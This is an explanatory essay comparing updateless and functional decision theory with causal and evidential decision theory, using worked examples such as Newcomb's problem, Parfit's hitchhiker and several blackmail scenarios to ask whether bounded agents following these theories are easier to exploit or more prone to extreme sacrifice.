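# Do updateless and functional decision theories make bounded agents easier to manipulate or more prone to extreme action?

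## How updateless and functional decision theories choose

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each act will lead to. Two theories dominate the academic field. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best, given what it now knows. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The two agree in nearly all ordinary situations, but they disagree when someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. Since 2009, a group of writers largely outside academic philosophy has developed two rival theories with such cases in mind, updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Both are about policies, which are rules that assign an act to each situation the agent might face. Under either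 theory, an agent should follow the policy it would have wanted to adopt in advance, even when the act that policy now requires does harm.

A policy of never giving in to blackmail is attractive because blackmailers have little reason to approach an agent known to follow it. But that protection fails if someone makes a threat anyway. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) describes a man whose secret would ruin him and a blackmailer who will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The man will never face such a demand again, so refusing would deter nobody. FDT still recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed a paper on the theory for a journal, calls this advice insane, since the demand has already arrived and a dollar would make it go away. How good the policy is depends on how often the protection fails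 and how much harm a failure does, and an agent with limited knowledge may misjudge both. It could end up easier to manipulate than an agent that simply takes the best option left to it, or it could do itself great harm for the sake of consistency.

### The four theories

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. An agent can take either both of two boxes or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts its choice, puts the million in the opaque box only if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves. Her forecasts are right 99 percent of the time.

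EDT recommends taking one box because that choice is evidence of a larger payoff, an expected $990,000 compared with $11,000 for taking both. CDT recommends taking both because the contents are already fixed, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the probability that the opaque box is full. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. He sides with CDT for any predictor that could exist today, which would rely on statistical patterns in how people choose.

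The fullest statement of FDT is *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome. A good predictor has an accurate model of that function, so the same output appears in both the agent's behaviour and the predictor's model. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different sum while the other stays the same. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. The peer-reviewed *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) says that implementations of the same function give identical results for logical rather than causal reasons. Mere correlation does not qualify,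 since if both calculators happen to be pink, repainting one would not change the other's colour.

UDT came before FDT. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI that can read its own source code and has received some input. If the code returned a different output, every program that calls it with that input would run differently, and so would any program that contains a logically equivalent routine. An ordinary Bayesian agent that observes something discards every possibility in which it would not have observed it. Dai's agent keeps considering those possibilities wherever its output makes a difference to them. His first version chose one output for the one input received. The revised version, which McAllister (2011) describes in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, scores every complete mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives,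 then looks up its output in the best mapping.

With *a* for an act, *x* for what the agent has observed and *U* for utility (how much the agent values an outcome, in dollars here), the four theories maximise different expectations:

- EDT: E[*U* | act = *a*, *x*], the expected utility given that the agent does *a* and has seen *x*.
- CDT: E[*U* | do(act = *a*), *x*]. The "do" means setting the act by hand, recomputing whatever the act causes and leaving everything else alone.
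- FDT: E[*U* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)]. Here the agent sets the output of its procedure on input *x* and recomputes everything that depends on that output, logically or causally.
- UDT: the sum over possible histories *E* of M(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*), where *f* is a policy and M(*f*, *E*) is the agent's estimate, formed in advance, of how likely *E* is if it follows *f*.

Under FDT's formula, an agent chooses an act, but Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which it chooses a whole policy. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. The policy version of FDT is very similar to UDT.

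### Parfit's hitchhiker

A problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates how the four choose. A man is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city in exchange for $1,000, which he would have to withdraw there. Nothing can force him to pay once he arrives, but the driver detects lies with 99 percent accuracy and leaves liars behind. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, being left to die is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

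CDT and EDT both evaluate the choice at the cash machine. CDT holds fixed everything the payment cannot cause, including the rescue, so a CDT agent refuses to pay the $1,000. EDT conditions on what the man has seen. He is already certain that he is in the city, so paying would give no further evidence of his survival and would only leave him $1,000 poorer. An EDT agent therefore refuses too. Both agents can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. The driver recognizes this 99 times in 100 and drives off, which gives each agent an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

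An FDT agent at the same cash machine varies something else, namely what its procedure returns for the input "I am now in the city". The driver's verdict, back in the desert, depended on that output. FDT therefore holds fixed the driver's skill and the terms of her offer, and lets her verdict move with the choice:

- Pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 expected cost.
- Refuse: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 expected cost.

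So the man pays, although he can see that he is safe. UDT reaches the same two sums by comparing "pay on arrival" with "refuse on arrival" using his prior, the probabilities he held before the observations in question. It doesn't treat anything he learned later as fixed, so the choice is already settled when he reaches the cash machine.

The driver can be much less accurate than this. If she judges payers and refusers correctly with the same probability *p*, paying costs $1,000*p* + $1,000,000(1 − *p*) in expectation and refusing costs $1,000,000*p*. The two are equal at *p* ≈ 0.50025, so paying is the better policy even if she does only very slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the $1,000,000 loss is a thousand times the $1,000 payment.

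Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker problem has the same structure as a Newcomb problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. The policy of leaving it is worth $990,010, against $11,000 for taking both, and the difference of $979,010 is the same as in the hitchhiker problem. Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, while Schwarz focuses on how the agents' success is measured. Among agents who already see a full box, the one who takes both does better by $1,000. FDT comes out ahead only if the comparison also includes which choices an agent gets to face. Much of the dispute over which theory "wins" is about whether to include this, and the hitchhiker calculation cannot settle it.

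### Two ideas in one theory

The hitchhiker's reasoning departs from CDT in two ways. Discussions often conflate them, but an agent can accept either without the other. The first is policy selection, in which the agent picks a rule without updating on what it has observed. The second is subjunctive dependence, the view that the agent's choice fixes the behaviour of every copy or model of its decision procedure.

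In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) distinguish decision theories using a causal diagram. It has the ordinary nodes for the decision, the prediction and the payoff, plus a node for the rule that generates the decision. The prediction depends on the rule. A CDT agent sets the decision node directly, which cuts its link to the rule, so no choice the agent considers changes the prediction. An FDT agent sets the rule, which affects both the decision and the prediction. It also doesn't condition on observations, since conditioning on a full box would block the path through the prediction. MacDermott et al. call the combination of these two steps "updatelessness".

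None of this yet requires an unusual view of causation. A predictor studies the agent's rule by ordinary physical means, and a version of CDT that chose rules without updating would also leave the $1,000 in the transparent box. The second idea earns its keep in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two agents run identical source code in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Changing one machine physically has no effect on the other, so updateless CDT still defects. It takes a logical notion of causation, on which changing how the code compiles changes it in both rooms, to make the agent cooperate for FDT's reasons. EDT cooperates as well, on the ground that one's own cooperation is evidence of the twin's. MacDermott and colleagues end up with six theories:

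| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updatelessness and subjunctive dependence expose an agent to different mistakes. An agent that does not update depends on its prior, so a bad prior continues to affect its choices after the evidence has come in. A clear example of this dependence is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks the agent for money because of what the predictor would have paid had a coin landed the other way. An agent that relies on subjunctive dependence has to know who is modelling it, and how well. If it mistakes a stranger for a twin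 in a prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates and gets the worst payoff if the stranger defects.

Nobody has yet explained how an agent could learn which facts depend logically on which others. Experiments can reveal causal dependence, but MacDermott and colleagues find no comparable procedure for logical dependence, even in principle, and they call this FDT's epistemic problem. Schwarz makes the deeper objection that the agent must suppose a mathematical function returns something it does not, and in mathematics anything follows from a false supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfying account, but answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. That shows people can reason this way, but it doesn't give an agent a method it could rely on against an opponent who wants it to get the answer wrong. Updateless EDT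 avoids the difficulty because it needs only correlations, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a related approach in a theory of learning agents. Its agents condition on their own actions, as EDT does, and learn from experience how far other agents resemble them, without using logical counterfactuals.

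### Following a theory and making a commitment

A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own future choices, and it is credible if others can tell that it binds. CDT and EDT agents are willing to make commitments. In the desert, either would sign an enforceable contract to pay, cutting its expected cost from $990,000 to $10,990. At the cash machine, it would then pay because the contract binds it, while still believing that refusing would have been better. An FDT agent pays without a contract because paying is the right choice under its theory.

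In practice, a commitment covers fewer cases than an updateless or functional decision theory does. It takes foresight, often takes resources to arrange, and applies only to situations its maker thought of. Its timing also matters. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a CDT agent that can rewrite its own code and will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, worth 2 to each if both cooperate and 1 to each if both defect. If the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, it makes itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If its first chance comes after the copying, it declines, because changing itself can no longer cause the copy to change. A CDT agent that binds itself is therefore safe only against forecasts that begin after it does so, and anyone who already has its original code can still exploit it.

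The driver only cares whether the man will pay, and her prediction is the same whether he is bound by a contract, follows a theory that tells him to pay, or is stubbornly honest. Schwarz uses this to propose a different design, which keeps CDT and changes what the agent wants. Someone too proud to submit to blackmail refuses under CDT, and a blackmailer who can predict this leaves him alone. So we can infer an agent's policy from its conduct, but very little about which theory, if any, lies behind it.

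Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"*, proposes to treat all of FDT as a single commitment, made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The recommendations stay the same, but nobody has to claim that a harmful act is rational when the agent performs it. A commenter on LessWrong was unwilling to give up that claim while a better account of rationality might still be found. The dispute makes no difference to an outsider deciding whether to threaten or deceive the agent, as long as the agent follows through on the commitment.

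Neal argues that CDT can also recommend taking one box, because near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the person's thoughts. If a faithful simulation is conscious, the person choosing cannot tell whether he is the original or the simulation. If he is the simulation, his choice to take one box causes the box to be full. The theories still disagree about a driver who only reads faces, because the driver runs no such simulation.

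### Bounded agents and two tests

The formulas above assume an agent that can evaluate every option and knows the structure of its world. A bounded agent has limited computing time, knowledge and self-control. It would run out of computing time quickly, because even two possible acts and 100 distinguishable situations give it 2^100 policies to score, roughly 10^30. Dai describes his algorithm as a brute-force search and leaves the hard part, estimating the logical consequences of each output, to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no realistic agent could solve their equations. They study the ideal case because they expect bounded versions of the theories to have similar relative strengths and weaknesses. They offer little argument for this, and most of the objections to FDT and UDT are reasons to doubt it.

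An agent with a poor model of other people can lose money even in the desert case. Suppose some drivers cannot detect lies and rescue everyone they find, but tell each passenger that they can. Let the hitchhiker give probability *c* to having met a real lie-detector and 1 − *c* to having met one of these bluffers. Judged from his prior, paying is the better policy whenever 980,010*c* is greater than 1,000, or *c* is above about one in a thousand. A driver who cannot detect lies can therefore collect $1,000 from an FDT or UDT agent by making her claim very slightly believable, but she gets nothing from a CDT agent. The agent that pays has calculated correctly, and may even regard the $1,000 as cheap insurance, but its policy makes bluffing profitable.

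An agent may also lack the self-knowledge that FDT requires. Schwarz observes that an FDT agent assumes it follows FDT. A person who follows it only on some days, or a machine trained into a mixture of habits, cannot be sure that the procedure it is reasoning about is the one a predictor has modelled. An agent may also fail to keep to its policy. Schmied calls it an empirical question whether a human being could do so with his life at stake. An agent that resolves to refuse threats but gives in under pressure still receives the threats and also bears the loss from complying.

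An agent counts as easier to manipulate if others gain more by shaping their behaviour to exploit it than they would against a CDT or EDT agent in the same position. The bluffing driver gains $1,000 more from the FDT agent, but a blackmailer who forecasts accurately and threatens only those who will pay does better against the CDT agent. Whether an agent is easier to manipulate can therefore depend on which kind of outsider it is likely to meet and whether it can tell the kinds apart. The outsider may also move early, as in a commitment race, where each side gains by committing before it learns the other's commitment.

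An agent is more prone to extreme action if it accepts large or irreversible losses that the other agent would avoid. This test applies to what the agent does once it is in the bad situation, however unlikely that situation was. By this test, Schwarz's man is more prone to extreme action, because he accepts ruin where a CDT agent would hand over a dollar, but the hitchhiker is not, because he gives up only $1,000. A policy can do well on average and still fail the test, and how much this matters depends on the probability of the bad situation. A bounded agent has to estimate that probability, often from evidence that its opponent controls.

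## Refusing a blackmailer who predicts accurately

Supporters of FDT count resistance to blackmail among its main practical advantages. Their standard example is Mechanical Blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that, once started, notifies the target and publishes the information unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program herself. She wants the money but doesn't want to expose herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay. In the basic version, her predictions are always right.

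If the notice arrives, a CDT agent reasons that the program is already running and that nothing it does now can change the prediction. It pays because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An EDT agent takes the notice as given and asks which act would be better news. It also pays, because paying would be news of a $1,000 loss and refusing would be news of a $1,000,000 loss. The blackmailer can work this out in advance, which makes both agents safe targets. The agents can work it out too, so if either knew that the blackmailer was about to study it, it would pay almost $1,000 for a device that forced it to refuse.

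An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure returned "pay" or "refuse" on receiving a notice. If it would pay, the blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If it would refuse, she foresees that and leaves the agent alone. FDT therefore recommends refusing even after the notice arrives, and so does UDT, because refusing is the better policy judged from the prior. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent would not want to switch to CDT for long enough to pay, since the blackmailer would target an agent that switched whenever it received a notice.

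### How accurate the blackmailer must be

Real predictors make mistakes, so an agent that refuses will sometimes receive a threat anyway. Let *d* be the demand and *L* the loss if the blackmailer's threat takes effect. Let *r* be the probability that a refuser receives the threat, and *s* the probability that a payer does. Refusing then has an expected cost of *rL* and paying has an expected cost of *sd*, so refusing is the better policy when

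*r* / *s* < *d* / *L*.

In Mechanical Blackmail, the right-hand side is 1/1,000. The comparison depends on how much less often the blackmailer threatens refusers than payers. How common blackmail is makes no difference, because it multiplies *r* and *s* equally.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who always threatens payers and mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 percent of the time. A policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so their agent refuses, even though it knows the blackmailer has mispredicted it. They say it would pay if the error rate were 0.011 percent. This must be a slip for 0.11 percent, since at 0.011 percent refusing would cost only $110 on average.

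If the blackmailer errs with the same probability *e* about payers and refusers, then *r* = *e* and *s* = 1 − *e*. Refusing is better when *e* / (1 − *e*) is below 1/1,000, which means *e* is below 1 in 1,001.

| Error rate | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $990 | pay |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $999 | pay, barely |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $999.90 | refuse |
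| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | about $1,000 | refuse |

So an FDT agent gives in to a blackmailer who is right 99 percent of the time, the accuracy of the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Parfit's hitchhiker benefited from a policy of paying even if the driver predicted barely better than a coin toss, because he gave up $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. Someone who refuses blackmail risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000, so refusing makes sense only against a much more accurate predictor. The same reasoning applies to Schwarz's example of the man who could escape ruin for $1. If ruin is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000, he should refuse under FDT only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. If the blackmailer is less accurate, FDT and Schwarz agree that he should pay.

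Even where refusing is the better policy, it concentrates the losses on a few people. With an error rate of 0.0009, a million payers would lose $1,000 each, or $1 billion in all. Out of a million refusers, 900 would be ruined by losing $1,000,000 each, for a total of $900 million, 10 percent less than the payers would lose.

A bounded agent also has to know the blackmailer's error rate very precisely. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,001, an observer would need to watch about 3,000 refusers without seeing the blackmailer threaten any of them. The blackmailer also gains by looking a little careless, because an FDT agent pays once it believes that she errs in more than about one in a thousand cases.

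How the blackmailer makes her predictions also matters. Levinstein and Soares imagine a predictor who goes only by eye colour, in a world where 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both of Newcomb's boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on its decision procedure. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that most ways of predicting people work like this. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. A blackmailer who chose her targets by nationality would threaten payers and refusers of the same nationality equally often, so *r*/*s* would be 1 and an FDT agent would pay, as a CDT agent does. MacAskill also objects that no sharp line separates a predictor who reasons about the agent from a mere statistical regularity, so a tiny change in how a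 forecast comes about could reverse FDT's advice.

### The termite letter

EDT has a weakness that CDT and FDT do not share. In XOR blackmail (named after "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is), a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would mean $1,000,000 in damage. An accurate predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She also predicts what the homeowner would do on receiving a certain letter, and she sends the letter in only two cases:

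- The house has no termites, and the homeowner will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the homeowner will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter describes this rule truthfully. The predictor does nothing to the house in either case, so despite the name there is no threat.

An EDT agent that has received the letter pays, because paying would mean the house is clean and refusing would mean it has termites. A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot affect whether the house has termites. FDT also recommends refusing, since changing the output of the agent's procedure changes when the letter comes but has no effect on the termites. If the house has termites with probability *p*, a refuser expects to lose $1,000,000*p*. A payer expects to lose that plus $1,000(1 − *p*), because she gets the letter whenever the house is clean. If *p* is 1 percent, the refuser's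 expected loss is $10,000 and the payer's is $10,990. Levinstein and Soares charge the payer the $1,000 even when she has termites and no letter comes, which slightly overstates the cost of paying but doesn't change the conclusion that refusing is better.

Defenders of EDT often reply to such cases that an agent who knows her own inclinations learns nothing more from her act. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this reply fails here because the rule in the letter links payment to a clean house however well the agent knows herself. EDT's reason to pay disappears only if she is already certain that she won't pay, since she then can't condition on paying. Updateless EDT also refuses, because before any letter arrives, a policy of paying gives no evidence about termites and only costs money.

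The payments can be far larger than the risk justifies. Soares and Fallenstein describe an earlier version in which an AI that trades shares estimates a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, an expected loss of $600,000. But if an honest researcher who has read its source code sends it a message of the same kind, the AI will pay any sum below $150 million. The researcher collects the money in the 99.6 percent of cases where there is no scandal.

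### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

CDT agents can lose money even without being blackmailed. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, so whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25 percent chance of holding the $3. On average, that box is worth $0.75 and the seller makes $0.25. EDT and FDT agents buy neither box.

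A CDT agent treats the boxes' contents as fixed. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities it gives to the seller having predicted "neither", "box 1" and "box 2". Box 1 holds money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. Since the three probabilities sum to 1, these two sums add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of holding $3. The agent values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. It then realises that the box is probably empty.

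Oesterheld and Conitzer then extend the example so that the loss is certain, not just expected. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The CDT agent cannot commit to buying nothing on Tuesday. It foresees that it will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

Being unpredictable would protect a CDT buyer only if the seller could guess the buyer's box no better than chance, because with a suitable prize she profits from any accuracy above one half. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and had reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A deterministic computer program whose source code the seller has read would be completely predictable. Tossing a coin would protect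 the buyer, but CDT never strictly prefers the coin to taking the box that looks better. If the seller can see the buyer toss it, she can empty both boxes in response, and CDT then recommends against tossing.

This is a more serious weakness than missing out on the million dollars in Newcomb's problem, because the seller profits from the situation and so has a reason to set it up. FDT's critics therefore can't present CDT as the safe choice for an agent that other people can predict. Their objection is about what an agent should do under FDT once the protection has failed.

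### After the threat has arrived

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer in his $1 example is extremely reliable but can err, so the man might receive the demand. Once he has, he can no longer choose not to be blackmailed, and Schwarz thinks it irrelevant how rarely refusers receive demands. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also finds it odd that FDT's high score for refusal comes from a scenario in which no demand arrives and the man therefore refuses nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an FDT agent supposes something impossible, but reply that a CDT agent does too, since it supposes that a perfect predictor would have been wrong had the agent acted differently.

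In Schwarz's Procreation example, which involves no predictor, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He values even a miserable existence, and if following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist. Under FDT he should therefore have children, and men in this position who follow FDT lead much worse lives than those who follow CDT.

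MacAskill's Bomb is the best-known example of this kind. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in the left box if the simulation showed her taking the right one, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor's failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, and a note from the predictor says that she was predicted to take the right box. Under FDT, she should take the left box, even though she will burn to death.

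The policy behind this advice has a very low expected cost before the prediction is made. If she values her life at $10 million, always taking the left box has an expected cost of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars, while always taking the right box costs almost exactly $100. MacAskill objects that she no longer faces any uncertainty when she chooses. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that knows the exact outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome. He thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy this principle, and FDT violates it. A commenter on his essay asked what the simulated person had seen. If the simulation saw an empty left box, its choice doesn't settle what she should do on seeing a bomb, and under UDT she should pay the $100. The example works only if the predictor predicted what she would do on seeing the bomb.

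A variant of Mechanical Blackmail posted on the forum LessWrong has the same effect with an ordinary demand. It replaces the program with a curse that will kill both parties unless the target pays $1,000. FDT still recommends refusing, and both die. The post argues that a dead agent gains nothing from its reputation or from other situations where refusing would have helped it, and claims that reasoning like FDT's has led to real people's deaths. In the break-even condition, though, death only makes *L* larger, however final it is for the target. For someone who values his life at $10 million, refusing is the better policy if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than one ten-thousandth as often as payers.

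In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives an example in which the harm is common. Everyone in the world is put to sleep. A predictor with 99.9 percent accuracy wakes you only if she expects you to cut off your own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. Waking up is very good for you. The case resembles Parfit's hitchhiker but requires a greater sacrifice, and FDT recommends cutting off the leg when the time comes unless losing it would be almost as bad as never waking. An agent in Bomb could follow FDT and expect never to burn, but here nearly every FDT agent that wakes loses a leg, while nearly every CDT agent never wakes.

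### Replies when the predictor can err

These examples can happen if the predictor sometimes errs, as Schwarz and MacAskill both allow. Some refusers then receive threats and need to know what to do. A common answer to the examples is that they are impossible, because a perfect predictor would never have threatened a refuser, so an agent that has received the threat must be wrong about the predictor or about itself. That answer holds only if the error rate is exactly zero.

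Doubt about oneself still matters when the predictor is fallible. Suppose an agent is 99 percent sure that it would refuse, and that the blackmailer always threatens payers and threatens refusers with probability 0.0009. If threatened, the agent should conclude that it is about 92 percent likely to pay. In Bomb, the predictor is so accurate that an agent with even a one-in-a-million doubt about its resolve should treat the note as overwhelming evidence that it will take the right box. In an ending written by a commenter on Schmied's post, the agent decides that its commitment must have been weaker than it thought, takes the right box and survives. Such doubt makes it unlikely that many people would burn for the sake of FDT, but it doesn't settle whether those who would are making a mistake.

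Another reply is that the agent may be the simulation, as in Neal's argument for taking one box. If the predictor works by simulating people who see the bomb, someone sure to take the left box should be almost certain she is the simulated person, because the real one would hardly ever see a bomb. Her choice then saves the real person $100. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we can stipulate an unconscious simulation, and that a self-interested simulated person would have no reason to care about the real one's money. The simulation reply can still work if the simulation has some error, but it doesn't apply to a blackmailer who relies on faces, reputations or past behaviour.

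The main defence of FDT is that a disposition to refuse protects an agent from blackmail, and an agent can't have that disposition while planning to drop it when a threat arrives. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, says that we should judge a policy by its expected value under the prior that defines the problem. Anyone who describes a person facing a bomb should also say how people come to be in that position, and then count all of them. MacAskill objected that an agent judging by its prior would order the avocado sandwich it had expected to like best, even after learning that it prefers hummus. Demski replied that the agent can have a policy of ordering whichever sandwich it turns out to prefer, and that this policy also has the highest expected value under the prior.

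This defence still holds when the blackmailer makes some errors, but only within the break-even condition. It justifies refusing a blackmailer who errs once in 10,000 cases, but paying one who errs once in 100. It also justifies the policy by its average result, which doesn't help the 900 refusers who are ruined. Someone who thinks an act should be judged by what it can still achieve has no reason to accept that average as the standard.

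MacAskill, Schwarz and Bentham's Bulldog can all grant that refusing is a good disposition. MacAskill's proposal, global CDT, applies CDT's test separately to acts, characters and rules, so paying is the right act for someone who has received the threat, but being a person who refuses may still be the right character. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, says that someone who has truly bound himself no longer makes a decision when the time comes. He carries out his plan like an automaton, so it may have been rational to bind himself even though nobody could rationally decide on the act. Schmied's reading of FDT as a theory of commitment also evaluates the disposition separately from the act, but keeps FDT's recommendations.

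This reading holds at any error rate, because it makes no claim about probabilities. I also think it describes much of the dispute correctly.

In practice, though, an agent that thinks paying is right and is free to act on that belief will pay, and an accurate blackmailer will treat it as a payer. An agent with that belief is protected only if it would refuse anyway.

Whether a disposition to refuse is worth having also depends on who is making predictions. Schwarz describes a demon who puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes from this demon, but those who would have taken one box in the ordinary problem leave with $1,000, while those who would have taken both leave with $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair, because the payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem,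 but they admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that people reward trustworthy characters all the time, while such demons are rare. The case for refusing blackmail depends on a similar empirical claim, that most of the people who might threaten an agent would leave it alone if they knew it would refuse.

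## Threats from those who predict poorly or not at all

Refusing to pay deters only someone whose decision to threaten depends on what the victim would do. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes threats work, gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Alice is an unconditional threatener, she makes this demand whatever Bob's policy is. If she also always presses the button when she isn't paid, Bob loses $1,000 by paying and $10,000 by refusing.

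CDT recommends paying, and so does FDT if we read Yudkowsky and Soares's formula literally. Alice's threat doesn't depend on the output of Bob's decision procedure, so refusing only loses him more money. UDT also recommends paying, because a policy of refusing people like Alice has lower expected utility even under the prior.

Bob may not know which kind of threatener he will meet. Let *u* be the share of potential threateners who are unconditional, and suppose the rest predict him perfectly. If his policy is to pay, all of them threaten him and he loses $1,000. If it is to refuse, only the unconditional ones threaten him, and he loses $10,000*u* on average. Refusing is the better policy only if *u* is below 10 percent. If Bob puts *u* at 5 percent when it is really 20 percent, he refuses and loses $2,000 on average, twice as much as a CDT agent.

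A refuser who receives a threat from this population can infer that it comes from an unconditional threatener, since the accurate predictors would not have threatened him. But if his policy were to pay for that reason, the accurate predictors would threaten him too. He can safely pay unconditional threateners only if he can recognise them by something other than the threat.

### Why threateners might stop looking

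Suppose Bob can recognise them. The table shows what Alice and Bob gain or lose under three policies he might have.

| | Bob pays every threat | Bob pays only unconditional threateners | Bob refuses every threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice predicts Bob first | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | no threat | no threat |
| Alice threatens unconditionally | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 |

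A CDT agent is in the first column, and FDT, read literally, puts Bob in the second. In the second column, Bob never does worse than the CDT agent, but he gives Alice a reason not to predict him, since she earns nothing if she does and $1,000 if she doesn't. She could write a program that sends demands automatically, send a subordinate who has no authority to negotiate, or just avoid finding out what Bob would do.

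This deliberate blindness is profitable only if victims respond to it. Suppose a fraction *q* of victims pay every threat and the rest refuse all of them. If Alice threatens everyone, she earns $1,000*q* − $500(1 − *q*) per victim, so she makes money if more than a third of them pay. But she would always earn more by predicting each victim's response and skipping the refusers. Victims can also raise the cost of blind threats by retaliating. In a variant from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out the threat costs him $11,000 and her $2,500, so blind threats make money only if more than five sevenths of victims pay.

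Defenders of FDT reply to the problem of blindness by asking how Alice came to be unconditional. An agent should step out of the way of a boulder that came loose by itself, because refusing to move doesn't make such boulders rarer. But if somebody rolls boulders at people because they step aside, stepping aside brings more boulders. Likewise, if Alice made herself unconditional because she expected people like Bob to pay, her threat depended on their policy at that earlier stage. FDT then recommends refusing to pay her, provided that a policy of refusal would have deterred enough threateners at that stage.

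I think this is the right reading of the theory, but it requires Bob to know Alice's history. He sees only a demand and perhaps evidence that she won't back down. She may have a violent temper that no one's policy could have changed, or she may have cultivated it because it gets results. Bad tempers can also become more common without anyone planning it, if people who have them prosper because their victims give in. In that case, Bob's refusal matters only to the extent that many other victims reason as he does. A bounded agent would have to estimate all of this while the threat is pending, when Alice has an incentive to make her temper look natural.

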